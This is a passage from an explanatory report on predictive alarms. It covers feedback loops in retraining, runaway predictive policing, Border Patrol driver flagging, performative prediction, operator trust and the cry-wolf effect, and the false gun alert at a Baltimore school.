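There is also evidence that the response works. The US research organisation MITRE (2025) reports 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes for cars with the system. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. It was only 9% for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, well below the earlier IIHS estimate, which covers only pedestrians.

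These figures don't measure the harm from false braking, but we can roughly estimate how much harm would cancel the benefit. At the rate assumed earlier, one false braking per 100,000 km, cars would brake falsely about 23 times for every rear-end crash. If the system prevents 49% of those crashes, about 1 in 47 false brakings would have to cause a similar crash to cancel the gain. Automatic braking therefore seems justified for front-to-rear crashes, unless false braking is much more common or more dangerous than that. The case is less certain for pedestrians, where the measured benefit is smaller.

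Suppose that software monitoring a street forecasts a 5% chance that a man will rob a shop within ten minutes. If such forecasts are calibrated and police stops would prevent half of the robberies, officers would stop 40 people for every robbery prevented, including 38 who were not going to rob anyone. A car that brakes needlessly usually just alarms its driver briefly, but each of those 38 people loses some freedom, and any stop can turn into a confrontation.

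Ten minutes is also long enough for a less drastic response, such as having an officer walk past the shop. That might deter a robbery without stopping anybody, and the officer could see whether anything else supports the forecast. If the man pulls out a gun, the officer may have only seconds to act, but no longer needs a forecast because the gun is visible.

If officers have to stop everyone the software flags, the software has in effect made the decision, even though an officer carries out the stop. For human review to be meaningful, the officer needs the time and authority to decide against a stop, and a reason other than the score to make one.

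## How acting on forecasts distorts the data that judge them

An alarm that leads to an effective response changes the records that engineers later use to judge and retrain the model. Suppose certain patients have a 20% chance of falling during their stay if nobody intervenes. A model correctly predicts 20%, which is above the 15% alarm threshold, and a nurse's response to the alarm halves the risk. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 fall instead of 200.

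An engineer then retrains the model on these records. Since 10% of the patients fell, the new model predicts 10%. That is below the threshold, so the alarms stop, the nurses stop responding and the risk returns to 20%. The next retraining brings the prediction back to 20%, and the alarms start again. The ward has 100 falls in one period and 200 in the next. Without retraining, it would have had 100 in both.

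Training on all past records doesn't solve the problem. The prediction then settles near 15%, halfway between the two rates, and small changes still move it back and forth across the threshold.

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a self-negating feedback loop, in which acting on a forecast can prevent the predicted outcome. In their example, a model predicts which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge. A high score prompts follow-up care, which keeps some of those patients at home.

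### Good alarms that look false

Prevented events also make a good alarm look like a source of false alarms. Suppose the hospital has another 9,000 patients with a 2% risk. They trigger no alarm, and 180 of them fall. If we count the falls that would have happened without a response, the alarm has a precision of 20% and a recall of 53%. The table shows what an auditor would calculate from the recorded falls alone.

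| Share of falls the response prevents | Recorded falls after an alarm | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 100 | 10% | 36% |
| 90% | 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 10 | 1% | 5% |

The model is equally good in every row, and only the response to its alarms differs. In the last row, patients with an alarm fall half as often as patients without one, so the model seems to rank patients worse than chance. An auditor who switched off the alarm in the third row because of its 2% precision would cause 180 more falls.

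### Forecasts that seem to confirm themselves

A response can also make a forecast come true. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts which patients will die. Doctors who trust a high score may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If they did this for 100 patients, 30 of whom would have survived with treatment, the records would still show 100 correct predictions.

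In policing, a forecast can seem to come true without affecting the amount of crime at all, because officers discover incidents only where they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two areas, and the urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day has three steps:

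1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is the system's current estimate of area A's share of the crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, this share settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If the system starts with one ball of each colour, every split of the patrols is equally likely, and collecting more data does not correct the estimate.

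In the urn model, if two areas' crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime tends to 100%. With rates of 10% and 11%, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send only 52% to the second area.

That result describes a limit that no police force would reach. At these rates, the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power 10/11. With one ball of each colour at the start, it would typically take about 30 billion recorded crimes for the first area's share to fall to 10%. If the second area had twice as much crime as the first, it would take only about 80. So for areas with similar crime rates, early luck and biased starting data matter much more than the eventual runaway.

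Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with drug-crime data from Oakland, California, gradually dropping older incidents. One area had 609 past incidents and the other had 379. Survey-based estimates of drug use suggested that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up getting all of them.

Residents also report crimes, including in areas without a patrol, and these reports weaken the feedback loop. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, the urn formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, only three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents in both areas report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is uneven. Their simulation of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, still seemed prone to runaway feedback when it included many reported crimes.

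They propose a correction that leaves the forecasting software unchanged. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the department discards 90% of the incidents they discover there. If they go to the other area 10% of the time, it discards 10% of the incidents from there. Let s be the first area's share of patrols, and let a and b be the two crime rates. The chances of keeping a new incident from each area are then

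first area: s × a × (1 − s)

second area: (1 − s) × b × s

The factor s(1 − s) is the same for both areas, so the kept incidents reflect the ratio of the crime rates. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct split. The method also discards a lot of data. If the crime rates are equal and 90% of patrols go to one area, the department keeps only 18% of the incidents. If every patrol goes to that area, the department keeps none, so the method works only if officers sometimes visit both areas.

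The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, fewer incidents occur where officers go, which counteracts the runaway loop. A later section covers audits of real forecasts of where crime would happen.

### Drivers flagged by the Border Patrol

The US Border Patrol uses forecasts to choose drivers as well as places. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that cameras record number plates and an algorithm flags vehicles whose starting point, destination or route looks suspicious. Federal agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver for something like speeding and often search the car.

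Later accounts rely on this investigation. Senator Markey's office cited it in a letter to the agency, and *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) credits it with breaking the story. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units also use financial data to choose people for stops.

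Officers learn what a car is carrying only if they search it. Suppose 1 in 100 cars carries contraband on both a back road and a motorway, and officers search 1,000 flagged cars on the back road and none on the motorway. They would find about ten loads, all on the back road. If the agency used these results to refine its patterns, it would wrongly conclude that contraband is more common on the back road.

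The available success rates have the same weakness. A former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no successful interceptions based on plate patterns alone. In Texas, a sheriff's deputy searched the car of a flagged driver, Alek Schott, found nothing, and said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers argue that the remark shows most of the department's searches find nothing.

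None of these statements is a measurement. Even a reliable success rate would not show how often unflagged cars carry contraband, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the algorithm does better than stopping cars at random.

The data also depend on what counts as a success. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver at the Border Patrol's request. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money. If the agency counted arrests as successes, this stop would support the forecast.

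The records may also omit the forecast's role. Tau and Burke found that police reports sometimes gave only the traffic offence or a vague reference to a tip. A fruitless search could then look like the result of an ordinary traffic stop, so an auditor could not count it as a false alarm. The Border Patrol's parent agency says strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers, but it does not discuss operational details. The total number of people affected is unknown.

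### Replaced parts and dismissed alarms

Maintenance records have a similar gap when technicians replace parts before they fail. Statisticians call the record of an early replacement censored, because it gives only a lower limit on how long the part would have lasted.

Treating replacement dates as failure dates can make a model predict a shorter life each time it is retrained. Suppose pumps last 300 days, a model predicts this correctly, and a maintenance team replaces each pump 30 days before its predicted failure. The records then show pumps lasting 270 days. A model retrained on those records predicts 270 days, so the team starts replacing pumps on day 240. After four retrainings, it replaces them on day 150, halfway through their real life.

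Leaving out the replaced pumps causes a different error. The remaining failures are the ones the model didn't predict. Many of these may have been sudden, which would leave the new model with few examples of gradual wear.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles the problem better by recording that a replaced pump lasted at least 270 days. This works if replaced pumps would have lasted about as long as similar pumps that stayed in service. But if the team replaces every pump whose vibration exceeds a certain level, there are no similar pumps left to compare. The team could run some of the removed pumps to failure on a test bench, which hospitals can't do with patients. This takes money and bench time but puts nobody at risk.

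Operators can also distort the data by dismissing alarms. Suppose a model has six past examples of patients swinging a leg over the bed rail, one of whom fell. When another patient does the same, the model predicts a 17% risk of a fall, and the alarm sounds. A busy nurse dismisses it. The patient slips to the floor and climbs back into bed unseen, and the software records the dismissal as "no fall".

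The model now has one recorded fall in seven cases, or 14%, which is below the 15% threshold. With the correct label, it would have two in seven, or 29%. The alarm stays silent for later patients who do the same thing, and the estimate will recover only if staff record another fall. A single wrong label can have this effect because the model has few examples of rare events.

Fybish and Susnjak describe a more general version of this problem, in which earlier predictions determine which cases enter the training data. For example, a lender learns who repays only among the applicants it approved. Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording a dismissal as the nurse's action and taking the outcome from incident reports or a later review of the video. That takes staff time, and incident reports would still miss a fall that nobody saw.

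### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these problems a common mathematical form. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. Let D(θ) be the pattern of cases and outcomes that appears when people act on a model with settings θ. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it helps to create:

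PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if, on the data that result from its use, no other model has a lower error. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its error on the data that result from its use, and a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk.

The alarm at the start of this section has no stable model. Any prediction of 15% or more triggers a response, and the recorded risk is then 10%. With any lower prediction, the recorded risk is 20%. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example to show that retraining can alternate between two models forever.

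A graded response can be stable. For example, nurses might do more for patients with higher scores, so that the true risk starts at 20% and falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point of predicted risk.

| Training round | Threshold alarm: predicted | Recorded | Graded response: predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
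| 3 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 13.8% | 13.1% |

With the graded response, the prediction settles at 13.3%, and 13.3% of patients fall. This model is perfectly calibrated on live data, but a model that always predicted 20% would keep the risk to 10%. Calibration on live data therefore doesn't show that a model leads to good decisions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises the same concern about models whose predictions shape outcomes and still match them so closely that no efficient test can distinguish the predictions from the real outcomes.

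The model with the best Brier score in this example predicts a 22.5% risk of a fall. That is higher than the untreated risk, but it prompts more care, which lowers the actual risk to 8.75%. Because rarer falls are easier to predict, the Brier score improves from 0.116 for the stable model to 0.099, even though the prediction is far too high.

Here the optimal model is also better for patients, but this isn't always so. If doctors withdrew treatment from every patient predicted to die, and all of them then died, a model that predicted death for everyone would have a perfect score.

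Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change.

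For squared error on a single predicted probability, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. In the graded example, ε is 0.5, and each retraining halves the distance to 13.3%. With the threshold alarm, a tiny change in the prediction can double the recorded risk, so no finite ε is large enough. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, although Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of their assumptions is dropped.

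They also prove that the stable and optimal models can't be more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. In the graded example this bound is 100 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful, since the actual gap is about 9 points. The theory also assumes that the same model always has the same effect, which would not be true if nurses responded less and less to an alarm over time.

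### Logging actions and modelling untreated risk

The easiest remedy is to log what people did as well as what happened. A useful log contains the forecast, the threshold at the time, whether the alarm sounded, who responded, what they did and when. The engineer in the first example would then know that the 10% came from patients whom nurses had helped. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that putting a forecast into use is a change of policy and that researchers should study its effect on decisions and outcomes. But logging takes staff time and creates a sensitive record of patients and nurses.

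A log doesn't record what would have happened without a response. If nurses respond to a random 80% of similar patients, an analyst can count each of the other 20% five times to represent the whole group. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, fails when everyone above a fixed threshold gets help, because there are then no unhelped patients above it to count. Hospitals often use such rules, for example by offering support to every patient who scores above 10 on an index of readmission risk (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025, *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*).

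Another remedy is to make the two forecasts mentioned earlier, here 20% if nobody responds and 10% if a nurse does, and base the alarm on the difference. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) finds that, under certain assumptions, a model of the risk without the system stays the same when engineers retrain it. However, this model doesn't minimise performative risk. It would predict 20% while the records showed 10%, so a buyer who checked it only against live outcomes might wrongly reject it.

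A model that repeatedly predicts risk for the same person can also count part of a treatment's benefit twice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* describes a patient whose blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after they start medication. If the model includes both the full benefit of the drug and the lower blood pressure, the predicted risk at the next visit is too low. The paper's simplest solution is to keep using the pre-treatment value of 140.

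This becomes impractical when several treatments affect several risk factors, so the paper also combines an ordinary prediction from the first visit with a separate model of how later changes affect risk. On records from 4 million people in Britain, predicted and observed risk differed by an average of about 0.1 percentage points for the combined version, compared with 0.5 for a version that modelled every treatment through its effect on risk factors.

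Those gaps reflect what happened to patients under the treatment they received, so they can't confirm the predictions for the treatment they didn't receive. These predictions depend on assumptions, including that the diagram of what causes what is correct. The method also assumes that two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure have the same indirect effect on heart disease. Keeping the old blood pressure value assumes that it would not have changed by itself.

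### Leaving some alarms unanswered

The most direct way to learn the untreated risk is to leave a random share of alarms without a response. Suppose the hospital does this for 50 of its 1,000 alarms. About ten of the 50 patients would fall, compared with five if nurses had responded. Ten falls would give an estimate of 20%, but with a 95% interval from 10% to 34%, the hospital couldn't tell whether the risk is above the 15% threshold. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 250 unanswered alarms and cause about 25 avoidable falls.

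Chen and colleagues try to get more information from each randomised trial. The untreated group gives an unbiased measure of how well a model predicts, but the usual analysis leaves out everyone who received the intervention. Averaging the AUC from the two groups introduces a bias, because the intervention has changed who has the event. The worse of two models can even have the higher average if its scores are more closely related to how much the intervention changes each person's risk.

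Their method, nuisance parameter weighting, corrects the data from the treated group before combining the two:

1. Use the untreated group to estimate each treated person's risk without the intervention. Count the person partly as an event and partly as a non-event, in proportion to that risk, and calculate the AUC.
2. Start again from the treated group's real outcomes, subtract the estimated effect of the intervention, and calculate a second AUC.
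3. Average these two values, then combine the result with the AUC from the untreated group.

The method was tested on data from a trial of 1,518 patients at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital. A randomly chosen group received a phone call after discharge to help prevent readmission. The analyses compared how well a newer risk model and the hospital's existing index predicted readmission. The table shows how many patients each analysis needed for an 80% chance of detecting the newer model's advantage.

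| Analysis | Patients needed | Biased? |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated group only | Over 1,000 | No |
| Simple average of both groups | About 500 | Yes |
| Nuisance parameter weighting | 200 | No, if the estimated risks and effects are right |

The fivefold saving may be overstated. The standard analysis used 423 untreated patients out of its 1,000 or so. It would still need about 423 patients even if researchers knew what would have happened to every patient without a call. The new method needed fewer than half that many, so the treated group's data can't explain the whole saving. Some of it probably comes from the fitted risk models, which could make the comparison look more certain than it is.

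Better evidence comes from tests in which Chen and colleagues knew the right answer. One test used laboratory results showing whether the bacteria in each patient's urinary infection resisted each of two antibiotics. The researchers hid one of the two results for each patient and ranked 31 models. The new method ranked them more accurately than the standard analysis did with samples of up to 1,000, while the simple average did worse than the standard analysis. The new method also reduced errors in most tests on simulated data, but its advantage shrank when the estimates of risk and treatment effect were poor.

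The method still needs a randomised trial, though it makes better use of one. Pausing the response for everyone would also give unbiased data, but Chen and colleagues point out that a hospital might then have to furlough its follow-up team or find it other work. A randomised trial can keep the team just as busy.

The ethical objection to withholding a response at random is that staff would knowingly leave someone in danger without help. The objection is strongest when the response is known to work and the harm is serious, so nobody should disable emergency brakes in a random share of cars to improve the training data. It is weaker for a phone call whose benefit is uncertain. In Michigan, the university's review board classed the trial as quality improvement, exempted it from the rules on human-subjects research and waived patient consent.

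A hospital can also limit the harm. If nurses have time for only half of the alarms, using a lottery to choose which ones they answer doesn't reduce the total amount of help. Or the hospital could randomise only cases close to a cost-based threshold, where responding costs about as much as it saves. This would help the hospital decide whether to move the threshold, but it would learn little about patients with the highest scores.

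The Border Patrol could let a random share of flagged drivers pass without harming them, but it would not learn what their cars contained. To find out whether flagged cars are more likely than others to carry contraband, the agency would have to search a random sample of unflagged cars, whose drivers nobody suspects.

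## How operators respond to predictive alarms

Nurses, air traffic controllers and technicians respond to an alarm based on their past experience with it, and they can trust it too much or too little. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people respond to every alarm in the same way.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting its silence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to do nothing without one, instead of checking the evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong alarm, as when a technician replaces a healthy gearbox because the software flagged it. An omission error is missing an event because no alarm sounded, as when a nurse doesn't look in on a restless patient because the camera hasn't raised an alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and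 found both kinds of error among experts and novices. People checked automated systems less carefully when other tasks competed for their attention, as happens on most hospital wards.

Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance is turning to other work when it is silent. Both terms apply whether or not the behavior turns out to be a mistake. A perfectly rational operator would base compliance on the alarm's precision and reliance on how often it is safe when the alarm is silent. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and missed events would reduce only reliance.

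Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the student had to press a key when it did. Three of the groups also had a voice alarm, which detected failures but didn't forecast them.

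| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures with no alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Average response to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response to a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to real alarms as fast as those with the perfect alarm, but they kept watching the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures that the alarm missed. Watching the gauge took attention away from the joystick. Their average tracking error was 182, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect alarm and 131 in the group with no alarm.

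The false alarms impaired performance more. Students took about four times as long to answer a real alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false ones. Their tracking error was 243, even though the researchers measured it before any alarm sounded in a trial. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. But the students may have glanced at the gauge early because they expected to have to check it anyway, since the alarm sounded in 72 of their 80 trials. The groups were also small, so the difference in tracking between the two faulty alarms could be due to chance.

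The students saw a failure in every second trial, and the screen showed after each trial whether they had been right. Operators who deal with rare events learn much less about an alarm's misses. Each day, the ward camera in the first section raised 288 false alarms and missed 0.3 dangerous windows, or about 1,000 false alarms for each miss. Its nurses would constantly see false alarms and almost never see a miss, so they could easily comply too little when the alarm sounds and rely on it too much when it is silent.

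### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to respond to true ones. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested for this effect by having 354 psychology students each play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 simulated nights, students saw the forecast low temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

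Most of the students also got advice from a program that recommended salting above a set probability. The researchers varied this threshold between groups to change the number of false alarms. In the table, compliance compares how often students' choices matched the advice with how often the choices of students without advice would have matched it. A value of 1.00 means the advice had no effect.

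| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with that advice | Share of alarms that were false | Freezing nights missed (calculated) | Compliance | Trust (1 to 6) | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

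Students who received the most false alarms complied less than those in the two middle groups, trusted the advice least and made the most expensive decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn call this effect moderate, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). But compliance was lowest in the group with the fewest false alarms, whose advice missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

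The experiment doesn't isolate distrust, because changing the threshold also changed the quality of the advice. The 10% threshold added 11 recommendations on nights when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 20%. Salting on those nights lost money on average, so students were right to ignore them. Obeying every recommendation would have had an expected cost of $962.50 a night with the 10% threshold and $920 with the 20% threshold. That $42.50 gap is slightly larger than the $37 gap between the two groups, so the worse advice could explain the extra cost without any loss of trust.

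Air traffic controllers get a similar forecast, a conflict alert that software sends when two aircraft are on course to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks to examine 495 of these alerts and how controllers responded. The team judged 45% of the alerts false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false ones, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or answered them later.

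A much more accurate alarm doesn't explain the difference between the controllers and the students. The worst rates in the field study overlap with those in the salting experiment, and rates varied more between centres than between groups of students. The subject of the alert doesn't explain the difference either. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots alerts about conflicts with other aircraft, and the pilots complied less as false alerts increased.

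A more likely explanation is that the controllers had their own evidence. They could see each aircraft's position and course on the radar display, and they often changed an aircraft's route before the alert sounded. Because they had already recognised the problem, they could dismiss a false alert without losing trust in the others. The students who made the salting decisions had only a temperature to check the program's advice against. When a conflict was hard to visualise, and the controllers' own evidence was therefore weaker, they relied more on the absence of an alert as a sign of safety and complied less with the alerts they received.

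The field study can't rule out a small cry-wolf effect. About 270 of the alerts were true, and *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on almost the same data, shows that they came from only five facilities. The facilities could also differ in traffic, staffing and training. The salting experiment assigned false alarms deliberately, so it is better evidence about cause, but the students risked only a small cash prize.

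An unanswered alert isn't necessarily a sign of distrust either. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many of these were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) used the length of each alert and the timing of any response to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route between airports were nuisances. Counting responses alone would make a controller who correctly ignored nuisance alerts look complacent.

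### Looking and seeing nothing wrong

An operator can usually check a detection by looking. If software reports that a patient is on the floor, a nurse can open the video and see whether the patient is there. A forecast of a fall concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so the nurse may see the patient lying quietly in bed whether the forecast is right or wrong.

Suppose a detector gives a 20% chance that a patient is on the floor, and the nurse looks and sees nobody. If she overlooks a patient on the floor 1% of the time and never sees one who isn't there, the chance that the patient is on the floor drops to about 0.25%.

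Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance of a fall within ten minutes, and the nurse sees on video that the patient is lying still. Perhaps 80% of patients who are about to fall are lying still, compared with 95% of those who aren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fall drops only from 20% to 17%. If the alarm's threshold is 15%, she should still go to the bedside. But the video looks the same as it would after a false detection, so she could easily dismiss the alarm.

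Waiting for clearer evidence uses up the lead time. This can be sensible when a fault takes weeks to develop, as it was for the helicopter gearbox that Bristow monitored instead of replacing. But a nurse who waits until the patient is halfway over the bed rail is responding to a fall that has already begun.

Operators' later experience also misleads them. When a nurse responds to a correct alarm and prevents a fall, the alarm looks false, as the previous section showed. An effective response can therefore produce a cry-wolf effect, in which nurses lose trust in the alarms, even when the forecasts are good. If nurses then dismiss alarms, their dismissals may also distort the training data.

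Air traffic controllers partly avoid this problem because they can already see the courses of the two aircraft and make the same forecast themselves. Other operators may not be able to see a patient's confusion or a thief's intention on the screen.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Human review can fail even when the evidence is easy to check. On 20 October 2025, police handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after Omnilert's software flagged his bag of Doritos as a possible gun. The software detects visible guns in footage from existing security cameras and does not make forecasts.

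The alert was supposed to pass through two human checks. Omnilert's own staff review possible guns before sending them to a school system, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. The school system's safety staff then confirm or cancel the alert, and only a confirmed alert should lead them to call the police. Other administrators receive the alert, and any cancellation, for information only. The school system's account, in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, gives this sequence:

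- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert's alert reached the school system for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a member of the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school.

Several officers then drove to the school. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that they pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the bag.

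The first check let through a picture of a snack, which is a tolerable error if the check is meant to pass on anything doubtful. The second check was quick and correct. Human review failed afterwards, when the principal acted on an alert that three reviewers had cancelled at least 11 minutes earlier. The principal had no role in confirming alerts but received them and could call an officer. The cancellation also didn't stop the police response, even though someone from the police department had taken part in the review.

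Acting on the alert was a commission error, but showing the principal a sharper picture or a probability would not have addressed the main cause, because the alert had already been cancelled in the system. A safer design would remove cancelled alerts from everyone's screen and have the police check an alert's status with the reviewers before sending officers.

The Baltimore Banner reported that the school system said afterwards that staff needed retraining. Teaching people whom to call could prevent the same mistake from happening again, but it is less likely to eliminate automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent that bias.

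On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. They allege in their complaint that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). The school system had a review procedure, but it didn't stop someone outside the review from setting off a police response. Many other people could face the same problem, since Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use its software.

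The reviewers would have found it harder to cancel an alarm based on a forecast. If software had predicted that Allen would fire a gun within the next ten minutes, they would have seen a boy eating crisps with his friends. The image could have shown them that he wasn't holding a gun, but not whether he would fire one in that time, so they would have had to decide mainly from the software's score.

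### Showing probabilities and evidence

Adding a probability to the advice has the clearest measured benefit. Some of LeClerc and Joslyn's students saw the chance of freezing as well as the recommendation. With the 20% threshold, this cut their average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. The best possible result was $920, so the probability closed about 45% of the gap. The improvement was about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20.

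A small reduction in false alarms helped much less. For students who saw no probability, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not improve compliance and lowered the cost only from $1,050 to $1,033, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Probabilities may help operators understand an alarm when no event follows. A student who reads "30% chance of freezing" expects no frost on most such nights, while one who reads only "apply salt" may conclude after a night without frost that the program was wrong. This matters more for forecasts, whose outcome the operator can't check in advance, than for detections. However, the probability has to be calibrated, or it will mislead people more convincingly than an alarm without one.

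Operators may also fail to act on a low probability even when it is above the threshold for action. In an earlier version of the salting task, the correct threshold was 17%. When the chance of freezing was just above that, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because a risk of about 20% seemed too small to act on. An alarm for falls might have a threshold of 2.5%, as in the earlier cost example, and a nurse who reads "3%" may well not respond. The display should therefore show the recommended action as well as the probability. Explaining the arithmetic may not be enough: in another round of the salting task, with 164 students and no probabilities, a written explanation of how the program weighed costs did not measurably improve decisions or trust.

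Designers can also show the evidence behind an alarm, such as a video clip or a vibration curve. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to find and explain incidents in video from patrol robots. In interviews, nine public safety professionals who tried it reported less manual work and more confidence when the tool explained its findings, but they worried about false alarms and privacy.

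Those reports describe how the professionals felt about the tool, not how accurately they used it. An explanation helps only if it makes people more confident in correct alerts than in wrong ones, and a fluent explanation of a wrong alert could increase commission errors. In the study, the software's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 15% higher than that of Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, but this doesn't show whether the people using it made better decisions. The tool also finds incidents that are already on the video, so its explanations can point to something visible.

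The evidence shown with a forecast can still expose some errors. If a shoplifting alarm comes with a clip of an empty aisle, the officer can see that the model is probably responding to the place, as some of the video models described earlier did. A clip of a patient loosening a bed rail lets the nurse check for herself that there is a reason to go. These benefits are plausible, but neither the interviews nor the salting experiments measured them.

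### Asking for a judgement before the score

A reviewer who sees the model's score first may look for reasons to agree with it. A hospital or police force could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score. The air traffic results give this idea some indirect support, because controllers who had already worked out the conflict handled false alerts well. But nobody in that study told the controllers to judge first, and their skill may explain the result. None of the experiments described here tested the procedure.

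An independent judgement is hard to get because reviewers know from the alarm itself that the model predicted trouble, even if the screen hides the number. The system would have to mix flagged cases with similar unflagged ones without labelling them. With equal numbers of each, reviewers would have twice as much work. An engineer deciding which pumps to service this month might have time for that, but a nurse with 20 seconds to reach a bed would not.

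### Limiting the alarm load

Alarm fatigue is a decline in attention caused by the number of alarms. It often occurs with the cry-wolf effect, but it could happen even if every alarm were correct. Staff time also limits how many alarms can be checked. At 30 seconds each, checking the ward camera's 288 false alarms would take a nurse 2.4 hours a day. Ten such cameras would occupy one person around the clock, so a nurse with other duties would have to skip some alarms even if she trusted them.

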